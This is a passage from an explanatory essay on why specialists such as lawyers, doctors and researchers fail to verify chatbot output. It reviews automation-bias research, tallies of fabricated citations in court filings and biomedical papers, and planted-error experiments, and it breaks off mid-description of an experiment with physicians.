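# Why experts skip checking chatbot answers in their own field

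## What checking is, and how it differs from doubt and from reliance

Specialists in law, medicine, research and other fields now use chatbots for work they trained to do themselves, such as summarising studies, drafting documents and answering technical questions. Some of the answers are wrong. A specialist could often find the error by opening the cited paper or redoing the calculation, but sometimes passes the answer on without doing either. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have proposed several explanations, borrowing much of their vocabulary from older studies of pilots and control-room operators who followed faulty automated advice.

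In an invented case, a kidney specialist with fifteen years in practice has to brief a colleague before an afternoon meeting on how to dose an antibiotic in dialysis patients. She asks a chatbot for a one-page summary with references. The page comes back in seconds and cites five papers, the fourth of which does not exist. She reads it, knows two of the journals well, finds nothing that clashes with her experience, and sends it on.

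She is an expert, meaning she has training and working experience in the field the chatbot's answer covers. The chatbot is a conversational program that runs on a large language model. The model learns from text and produces an answer piece by piece, each piece being a likely continuation of the text before it. Some chatbots can also search the web. The fourth reference is a fabrication, meaning plausible output with no basis in fact or in the cited source. Many writers call this a hallucination.

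She judged the summary's plausibility by whether it sounded right to her, without consulting a source. Checking, which most of the research literature calls verification, instead means comparing a claim with a source outside the chatbot or working it out independently. Slow and attentive reading does not count, and neither does asking the chatbot whether it is sure. An answer may mention sources without giving the reader anything to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% contained language that attributed claims to some source, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address.

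### Skepticism, verification and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use conversational AI to get a task done. It distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which everyday talk about "trusting AI" conflates. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need verification. Verification is checking the answer against at least one other source. Reliance is whether the answer affects the person's decision. The review also distinguishes attempting verification from succeeding at it, because a person can consult a source and still miss the error.

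On their account, skepticism can start in two ways. Something in the answer may look wrong, such as a reference dated before the drug came to market. Or the reader may know that some kinds of content, such as references, are error-prone, and be wary of them however good they look. The kidney specialist's fourth reference looked fine, so only the second kind of skepticism could have stopped her.

Checking, doubt and reliance don't always go together in practice, as small changes to her case show. Suppose the fourth reference does strike her as odd, but the meeting starts in ten minutes and she sends the page anyway. She has doubted without checking. Suppose instead that she searches for the title, finds a real paper with nearly the same name, mistakes it for the cited one and moves on. She has checked the reference, but the check failed. Or suppose a chatbot's mistake embarrassed her last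 month, so she deletes the summary unread and writes the note from memory. She has rejected the answer without checking it, and if the dosing advice was sound, she has lost useful information.

Checks that fail are easy to overlook, and the best evidence for them predates chatbots. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had practised for about four hours, passed a skills test and been warned to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of those five seemed not to have taken in what was on the screen, an effect the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".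 Five people is a very small sample, but in the same group's earlier experiments, up to half of those who followed wrong advice had also opened all the information they needed to reject it.

### What the studies measured

Most research on chatbots cannot distinguish these cases. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and mark whether each one examines reliance, verification or skepticism. All 18 examine reliance, six examine verification, two examine skepticism, and none examines all three. The two marks for skepticism are a little generous, because the review lists only disagreement with the AI, the accuracy of the final decision and the depth of people's searches as outcomes for those studies, and a reader has to infer doubt from these. The studies also provide little evidence about experts. Most tested members of the public or students, and the clearest exception, a field experiment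 with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, is marked for reliance only.

The difference between checking and doubt matters because researchers often test a warning or a new interface, see reliance on wrong answers fall, and conclude that people became more careful. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and readers accept them all. A warning then makes readers so uneasy that they reject a random fifth of the answers. On average, they now accept eight wrong answers instead of ten, and an experimenter who records only the wrong answers will report a 20% drop in reliance on them. But the readers haven't opened any sources, and they have also rejected an average of 18 correct answers.

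An experimenter who also tracks the right answers would notice random rejection. But a reader, especially an expert, may also reject a wrong answer without checking because they already know better. A cardiologist who strikes out a wrong dose from memory relies less on the chatbot, but she hasn't compared the dose with anything outside her own memory. Conversely, if the answers are right, a person can check every one and still rely on them all.

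The standard measures were not designed to detect any of this. The most common one is whether a person's final answer agrees with the machine's. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that this cannot distinguish following the advice from already having the same answer. Some researchers therefore record the person's answer before and after the advice and measure how often it switches or how far it moves. This is better evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the person looked anything up, so Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to track source-clicking and other verification behaviour directly.

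In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recruited 199 people online and gave each of them six factual multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited. Some people checked regardless of context, while others accepted the chatbot's answers by default. Their existing views of chatbots influenced the decision to check more than the properties of the answer did. A warm conversational style instead affected agreement, as people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. The factors that affect checking can therefore differ from those that affect reliance.

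In the same experiment, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. A log of visited pages therefore shows only that someone tried to check an answer, not whether the check succeeded. The participants were members of the public answering questions such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, so the figures do not transfer to specialists at work, but the method would. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) uses a similar method, logging whether participants follow the model's links or search independently, and recording agreement with the model as a separate outcome.

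Satisfaction is a worse proxy for checking than agreement is. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants' hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform. Satisfaction stayed high on all of them, even those with less accurate references.

### Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

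Writers on chatbots take two terms from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked on simulated flight, described it in 1996 as using an automated aid as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency, the older term, means monitoring or checking an automated system too little, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot so fully that she stops watching it.

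Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka had 80 undergraduates monitor gauges and a map through eight simulated flights. Some students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also made six recommendations that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

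These students followed the aid even though they were skeptical of it. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They also did better overall than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so relying on the aid was not foolish, even if it hurt their performance on the trials where the aid failed.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, connect the two terms by asking how a person comes to follow wrong advice. She may cross-check too little, which is complacency carried over to a decision aid. She may see the contrary evidence and discount it. Or she may look at the evidence without paying attention to it, like the students in the life-support simulation. Telling people to check more directly helps with only the first of these problems.

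*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that both complacency and bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object that the word "complacency" passes a value judgement on the expert and invites the wrong remedy. They had studied clinicians who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others, and the harmful effects could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool. One mechanism they propose does not involve excessive trust. Readers spend time and attention explaining away false prompts, which leaves less of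 both for the rest of the image.

The definitions in these findings apply well to chatbots, but the numbers apply much less well because checking a chatbot's answer can take more work. The student in the life-support simulation could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings with a mouse click, whereas the kidney specialist has a page of claims to check and five papers to find.

Overreliance is the preferred term in newer work on chatbots. It means relying on a wrong answer, or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, and that trust, an attitude, is only one of its causes. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

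### When skipping a check is reasonable

Nobody can check everything a chatbot says. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking, and an expert who checked every one would have found the answers faster in a library. Some of what looks like complacency is a deliberate choice about where to direct attention. Alberdi and colleagues report the view of human-factors researchers Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators often knowingly depend on an unreliable tool when their workload is high, to save their mental resources for other tasks.

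Skipping is reasonable when an error would cost little, less than the check itself. A lawyer who asks for a livelier title for a talk has nothing to verify. It is also reasonable when an error would soon show itself. A programmer who asks for a script to rename some files can run it on a copy and see what happens. (That excuse does not stretch to a script that handles passwords, because code with a security hole runs just as smoothly as code without one.)

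Skipping a check is a failure when the stakes are high and the error will stay hidden until it has done harm. Fabricated references in a court filing are an example. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have treated them as failures of professional verification, not as excusable faults of the tool. Skipping the check is worse when an expert's name is on the work, because the people who receive it tend to assume that she has checked it.

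Researchers disagree about whether to grade such decisions by their outcome or by the person's strategy. Under outcome grading, relying on an answer is appropriate if the answer is right and inappropriate if it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues lean toward this view and would call it overreliance when a person relies on the model and does not get the result she wanted. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) recommends grading the strategy, partly because reliance graded by outcome can only be measured after the fact. For skipped checks, grading the strategy seems clearly better, because an expert has to decide whether to check before she knows if the answer is right. Sending on unread references is an unsound habit even when the references turn out to exist. By that standard, the kidney specialist would have made a mistake even if all five of her papers had been real. A wrong dose could have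 hurt a patient, no later step before the ward was likely to expose the error, and looking up five titles would have taken a few minutes.

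## How often experts skip checking

Nobody knows how many real experts work the way the kidney specialist does. Court decisions and scientific papers contain thousands of errors left by professionals who didn't check, but researchers can count only the ones somebody later noticed. Surveys and interviews also reach people whose shortcuts never caused trouble, but they depend on respondents describing themselves accurately. A few researchers have watched people at work, in samples of ten or sixteen.

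### Lawyers in court records

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about AI fabrications since April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, and he adds a few in which AI use remained an allegation. Most entries involve citations to cases that do not exist. Others involve real cases that the filing misquotes with invented text or misdescribes.

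Most of the 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Of the 50 decisions he had listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 28 involved such people, 21 involved lawyers and one involved a prosecutor. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the rows of his spreadsheet on 12 October and found lawyers in 587 of the 1,492 US entries, or 39%. A vendor's count is only a rough guide, but it is close to the share in the January entries. If lawyers make up about 40% of the whole database, they account for somewhat more than 900 cases worldwide. By the same count, only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers carried a professional sanction, and many entries record no more than a warning.

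Lawyers seem to make up a smaller share of incidents in the United Kingdom. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classified 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. Of these, 18 involved lawyers or law-firm teams, 64 involved people representing themselves, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures describe his collection and do not establish which group makes more errors.

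The number of recorded cases grew steeply until this year. Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Counting all parties worldwide, Charlotin was finding two or three cases a month before he started the database. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was finding five or six a day by December 2025.

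In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which the court or the other side blamed AI for errors in a lawyer's filing, and looked up the lawyers' firms. Of the 129 firms, including two government offices, 65 were solo practices and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers, together making up 90% of the total. Only two had more than a thousand lawyers. The AI tool was identified in the record in 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

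The 90% figure doesn't establish that lawyers in small firms check less. They may well do so, and Pfefferkorn describes heavy caseloads and thin support as likely reasons. But she also describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so a large share of any list of lawyers would come from them. We would need to compare them with the firms that file AI-assisted briefs without incident, and no one has a list of those. A solo practitioner also has no colleague to catch a bad citation before filing. Large firms could employ just as many people who skip the check but have more people who correct the errors.

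### False references in biomedical papers

False references in scientific papers can stay in print for years because readers, unlike a lawyer's opponent reading a brief, rarely have a good reason to look up the citations. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used software to search for false references in 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers dating from January 2023 to February 2026.

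For each reference with an identifying number from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, the software compared the details in the paper with the record under that number. It excluded mismatches caused by formatting errors. A language model then screened out references that were merely abbreviated or misworded, and the software searched PubMed and three other databases for the rest. If the title appeared in none of them, the researchers classed the reference as fabricated.

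Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references that they could verify. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

A reference to a nonexistent paper is unusually good evidence that nobody checked it. A mistake about a real paper may only mean that an author opened it and misread it. If the paper doesn't exist, none of the co-authors can have found it, and the journal's reviewers didn't stop the reference either.

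It is less certain that chatbots caused the false references. Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale, as possible causes, and Practical Neurology notes that they could not determine which was responsible. References invented on purpose would not be evidence that experts skip checking. But the timing suggests that AI was involved. Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, that the rise went "vertical" in 2024, soon after AI tools became common in research. Most of the affected papers also contain just one or two false references among several dozen, which looks more like a mistake than fraud.

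The count has errors in both directions. Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them, and found that its precision was 91%. If that figure applies throughout, about 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. But the researchers did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed, and they excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, some of which may also be fabricated, so the true total could easily be higher.

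*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compared the rate of untraceable citations in four large collections before and after language models arrived, and attributed only the increase to fabrication. Papers contained untraceable citations long before chatbots existed, because people mistype titles and databases have gaps. The comparison keeps such errors out of the total, but it cannot show whether any particular reference is fake.

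### Why these counts give no rate

Neither record shows how often experts skip checks, because a case enters the record only if a chatbot fabricates a citation, the lawyer fails to check it, somebody notices, and a judge writes about it.

Charlotin's database cannot show how often lawyers skip checking, because very different rates can produce the same number of cases. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs drafted with a chatbot, and any lawyer who checks finds the error. If the chatbot fabricates a citation in 30% of the briefs, 1% of lawyers skip the check, and the courts catch everything that gets through, the result is 30 cases. The result is also 30 cases if the chatbot fabricates a citation in 1% of the briefs, 60% of lawyers skip the check, and the courts catch half of what gets through. To tell these situations apart, Charlotin would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with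 AI and how many of those they checked and found correct, and no court collects that information.

The same problem makes the latest figures hard to interpret. According to Robert, the quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The last number will certainly grow. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth quarter's total, so Charlotin must still have been adding older decisions. But the number fell 19% over the first three quarters, and that fall may well be real. Charlotin largely attributes it to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers could be checking as often as before, or even less often, and still be caught less.

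Skipped checks go unnoticed partly through luck and partly because some errors are much harder to catch than others. A legal opponent who searches for a fictitious case finds nothing and becomes suspicious at once. If the case is real but doesn't support the argument, the opponent has to read it to find out. A hostile reader may never see the errors in private memos, advice to clients or lecture notes.

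Audits of published papers also leave out skipped checks that are caught before publication. Topaz began his audit after this happened to him. An AI tool he had used to polish a paper's grammar and formatting inserted a source that did not exist. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove. The journal queried the reference before the paper was published.

### Are the lawyers who get caught outliers?

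Charlotin doesn't think the cases show a profession in trouble. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes a similar point, comparing an earlier total of 719 with the vast number of cases that reach US courts every year. It adds that the number would probably still be relatively small if it included the fabrications that courts missed.

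Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases. Courts called out one of them four times in 30 days, and it would be odd to treat him as typical. The biomedical figures are also reassuring, because even at the early 2026 rate, the software found no fabricated references in 276 out of 277 papers.

Fabricated references are rare in the filings and papers that anyone has examined, but that doesn't mean experts rarely skip the check. Every lawyer caught by a court had skipped or botched a check and had also happened to receive a fabricated citation. Lawyers who skip the check but receive real citations don't appear in the database, so more people must skip the check than get caught. The gap will widen as chatbots fabricate less. Court records can't show whether the ratio is two to one or a thousand to one.

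### What professionals say about themselves

Surveys can capture skipped checks that did no harm, because people can admit to them. But the survey figures that get the most attention measure how many professionals use AI, not how many check its output. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates, law students who spend a summer working at a firm, said they used AI at work, up from 80% the year before. Bove cites an American Medical Association report that over 80% of US physicians now use AI professionally, for tasks such as summarising research and preparing clinical documents.

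Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues came closer in 2025 by surveying knowledge workers about the critical thinking they did while using AI, but their results also depend on what the workers remembered and chose to report.

Such reports are likely to overstate checking, most obviously because lawyers and scientists have a professional duty to verify what they sign. Admitting to a skipped check means admitting to a breach of that duty, even on an anonymous form. Researchers are reluctant even to disclose that they used AI. Bove reports that an American medical journal found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, while only 9% of researchers had disclosed using AI when the journal asked them before submission. This gap isn't firm evidence about checking, but people have even less reason to be candid about a check they skipped.

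People also disagree about what counts as checking. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, a study of academic researchers at work (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), some participants treated agreement between two chatbots as a form of verification. Others asked the same chatbot for better sources. Someone who does either could truthfully tick "I always verify AI output" on a survey without ever consulting a source outside a chatbot.

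Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other research output. One of them, a doctoral student in law, was also among those who called verification essential whatever the topic. In a survey, he would presumably have said that he checks. He may be right, but the researchers point out that the occasion to check may never come.

Self-reports can also overstate how often experts skip checking. A doctor who admits that she doesn't always check may be thinking of the times she asked a chatbot to shorten an email. A better survey would ask respondents about the last chatbot answer they used in professional work, or another particular occasion, and which sources they opened before using the answer. Respondents would still rely on memory, but they would have less room to generalize in ways that flatter them.

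### Watching people at work

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. A question-answering system searched the papers for relevant passages and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answers. The experts then read the answers for the first time, thinking aloud and pointing out errors.

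The ten experts were good at judging the science. All of them spotted places where the system had got a paper wrong, and eight noticed incorrect details in answers that were broadly right. They were much worse at noticing fabricated citation details, such as false author names, journals or page numbers. Only one mentioned any, and that was by chance, because the system had garbled the expert's own name.

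In the second half of the session, the researchers gave the experts a checklist of specific kinds of error, including fabricated citation details, and many more experts then found them. The paper's table gives the number as eight and its text as five, but even the lower figure means that half the group had earlier missed false details about papers they had written.

This study measured whether experts noticed false references, so it doesn't show that one in ten experts checks citations. The researchers asked for first reactions to answers about papers the experts knew very well. Nobody was about to publish the answers, and an expert might reasonably have thought a wrong page number too trivial to mention. The system also ran on a small, older model that probably fabricates more than current chatbots do. However, the experts had come specifically to find faults, which gave them more reason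 to look than they would have in their ordinary work. If they still overlooked false references, reading for plausibility is a poor safeguard, even when the reader wrote the cited paper.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues, at City St George's in London, studied chatbot use in conditions closer to ordinary work. Their 16 participants shared their screens and described their thoughts while spending half an hour on a research task they had already planned to do with a chatbot. To avoid prompting anyone to check the chatbot's answers, the researchers said only that they were studying how people look for information, and explained their interest in verification afterwards.

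Participants checked a fair amount, by following links, searching for titles in Google Scholar and looking for quoted phrases in the original papers. They also accepted a good deal without checking. Six explicitly noted an inaccuracy and accepted it without checking further. One of them saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". That was probably sensible, since the same person did look into where a dataset came from, which mattered more for the task.

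Another participant's choices are harder to defend because chatbots had given her inaccurate quotations before. She checked one quotation against the source, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and accepted it as correct. She did not check the quotation before it or the two after it. The researchers say that one successful check can induce this "state of trust". General distrust did not guarantee checking either. Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models, but they used them anyway because they were useful.

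These participants were less expert than the NASA group. Eleven were doctoral students and five were postdoctoral researchers, and ten of the 16 had worked on their topic for a year or less. They had research training, but many were using the chatbot to learn about a new topic, so the study is weaker evidence about specialists working in their own field than its setting suggests. The sample of 16 volunteers, recruited from university mailing lists and research groups, is also too small to give a rate for researchers in general.

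Being observed could have made participants more careful than usual, even though they did not know what the observer was looking for. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions that people are aware of making. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most of the quick decisions not to verify. Participants may mention deciding not to open a source, but someone who reads a paragraph, finds it reasonable and moves on has nothing to report, so even a researcher watching the screen will undercount skipped checks.

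## Whether experts catch planted errors

Court records and audits leave out every error that nobody noticed. Researchers can avoid this gap by planting errors in AI output, giving it to people who should be able to spot them, and counting how many do. In two recent studies, one of PhD students and one of people with teaching experience, participants missed between a quarter and a little over half of the planted errors.

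Suppose a researcher wanted to test specialists like the one who forwarded the dosing summary. She would recruit forty kidney doctors and confirm that they are in practice. She would have a chatbot write six one-page summaries and check that all six are right. Then she would prepare a second set in which three of the six recommend a wrong dose. A computer would randomly assign each doctor to one set, and the doctors with the unaltered set would be the control group. Everyone would have the same time and reference books, and graders who didn't know which set a doctor had received would score the dosing advice. The two groups differ only in the three altered pages, so any difference in their average scores beyond what chance would produce comes from the errors.

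The score would measure how much damage the errors did, but not how the doctors missed them. A doctor who never opened a reference book would get the same score as one who opened it and misread the table. Telling them apart would also require a record of what each doctor looked up.

### Forty-four physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with this design that ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. The results cover 44 registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and conventional diagnostic resources. The 22 physicians in the control group had access to ChatGPT's unaltered advice. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted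 clinically significant errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

Akhtar and colleagues (2025) described the scoring in *Trust or Verify?*, the plan they registered before the trial. For each patient, a physician listed three likely diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose one as the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Every part earned points, and the total was converted to a percentage. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice the participants had received.

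Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on this diagnostic reasoning score, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Their top-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for the score and 18.3 for the top-choice diagnosis. With only 44 participants, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were 8.3 and 10.0 points.

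These averages probably understate how badly the physicians did when the advice was wrong. If the averages cover all six patients, as the registered plan suggests, the flawed-advice group received good advice on three of them. If the physicians did as well on those three as the control group did, they averaged about 62% on the other three, both for the reasoning score and for the top choice. This is an estimate, because an obvious error in one case could have made a physician warier in the next. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably even steeper among those who did.

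All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. It would be easy to conclude that the training failed, but the trial cannot show that, because no untrained physicians took part. Untrained physicians might have scored 73% with the flawed advice, or they might have scored 50%. What the trial does show is that doctors remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training. (The same group has since tested accuracy cues on 72 AI-trained physicians, and Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, report a gain of 7.6 points.)

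The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so "harm" may not be quite the right word. These physicians might have averaged 62% on the three altered cases even on their own. If so, the wrong advice didn't lower their scores, and the control group did better because it had good advice.

The trial also can't distinguish skipped checks from failed ones. For a written case, checking means working through the findings independently or looking up the condition. Both outcomes are scores for the physicians' answers, so a physician who copied ChatGPT's diagnosis without doing either would lose the same points as one who worked through the case, reached the right diagnosis, and then gave it up because ChatGPT disagreed.

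### Is wrong advice worse than none?

Two older experiments include the comparison that the physician trial lacks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. The journal *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), but the experiment used GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023.

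The researchers chose a realistic business problem, involving figures and interviews, because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and gave it to 373 of the consultants. The errors were therefore the model's own, not planted. Consultants who worked without AI got the answer right 84% of the time. The figure was 71% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also got an overview of how to write prompts. Access to GPT-4 made the consultants less accurate on a task much like their daily work.

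The consultants had good reason to use GPT-4, though. The other half of them worked on 18 tasks it could handle, such as developing ideas for new products. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better solutions than those without it. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard to a consultant, so someone who had found GPT-4 useful would have had little warning that this problem was different.

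Consultants without AI spent an average of 38 minutes on the hard problem, compared with 31 minutes for those with GPT-4 and 26 for those who also had the overview. The group that spent the least time was also wrong most often. They may have checked less, but the times don't establish this, because a chatbot also saves time on writing. Answers written with AI were also rated more coherent, averaging 6.9 and 7.3 in the two AI groups compared with 5.9 without AI, so a client might well have found a wrong answer convincing. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

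In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw what they took to be an AI's assessment, and then answered again. When the assessment was right, correct diagnoses rose by 13.2 points on everyday cases. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

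So in at least 24% of the answers to the cases with wrong advice, a doctor had already reached the right diagnosis and abandoned it for the machine's answer. The kidney specialist's failure was different, because she never did the independent work.

### When checking is the job

The physicians and consultants had to produce a diagnosis or a recommendation, and finding errors was only a means to that end. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to verify deep research reports claim by claim. These reports are long documents that an AI system writes after searching for and reading sources.

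The participants, whom the paper calls "PhD-level" specialists, were PhD students in five fields, including control theory and public health. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked. The researchers preferred students to professors because senior researchers in a pilot had broad expertise but were often less attuned to fine details. Each student wrote six research questions about their own specialty. AI systems wrote reports answering the questions, and the student picked the three they felt most confident verifying.

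The students then judged whether the scientific literature supported a sample of about 40 claims from each report. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. To make most of these, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error, such as an invented reference, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. The other tests were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

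The students got 87 of the 143 tests right, or 60.8%. Of the claims tested, 120 contained a planted error and only 23 were sound, so a student who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%. At most 23 of the students' 56 mistakes could have been rejections of sound claims, so they missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%.

Failed checks probably explain more of the misses than skipped checks do. Checking was the whole task, and the benchmark's 944 claims took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. Huang and colleagues had noticed in their pilot that attention faded as a report went on, so some students may still have checked less carefully late in a session. But a difficult claim could take hours to resolve, and the evidence might be scattered over several papers. The students also reported high confidence in their verdicts, so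 they had little sense of which checks had failed.

In three more rounds, the students saw verdicts and reasons from AI programs built to check such claims, and could change their own verdicts. They didn't know how good the programs were. By the last round, their accuracy had risen to 90.9%.

The paper also reports that a program was wrong on 39 of the test claims. The students had originally been right about 23 of these, and they switched to a wrong verdict on only four. They apparently resisted bad advice better than the general practitioners did, but they had an advantage because they had already investigated the claims and could compare the program's evidence with their own. They had been wrong about the other 16 claims and stayed wrong on all of them, since advice that matched their own mistake gave them no reason to look again.

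### Noticing an error without acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI rater, not a chatbot. The rater scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a reason for each score. The study is useful here because it measured separately whether people noticed an error and whether they changed their own answer.

Twelve raters recruited from universities in Taiwan scored 12 videos without help. They then saw an AI's scores, rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters to "verify, don't copy", but did not mention that they had planted errors. They discarded any planted error that a rater could not fairly have identified from the video, which left 26.

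The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, where a catch means marking agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters caught 29% of errors of two points, but still only 55% of errors of four points, in which the AI appeared to give the lowest possible score when it had really given the highest, or the reverse.

The raters seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. A rater who keeps a sound rating after seeing a wrong score has done the right thing, so the low revision rate does not show a failure to act. Of the ratings that did change after a planted error, only 17% moved toward the false score. The raters failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, but the errors therefore did little damage to the final ratings.

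That result probably depends on the raters having recorded their own scores before seeing the AI's. A professional who starts from a chatbot's draft has no earlier answer of her own to keep, and any error she doesn't flag stays in the finished document.

The raters were also experts only in a loose sense. They needed a bachelor's degree and some teaching experience, but did not have to know the subject of every video. The AI rater caught a biology video's mistake about when a cell copies its DNA, but all 12 human raters accepted it, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. Ratings of teaching are also partly a matter of taste, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. A score that is two points off is therefore a less definite error than a reference to a paper that does not exist.

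### Contrary evidence on the screen

People can miss an error because the evidence against it takes effort to find. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made such evidence easy to see in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

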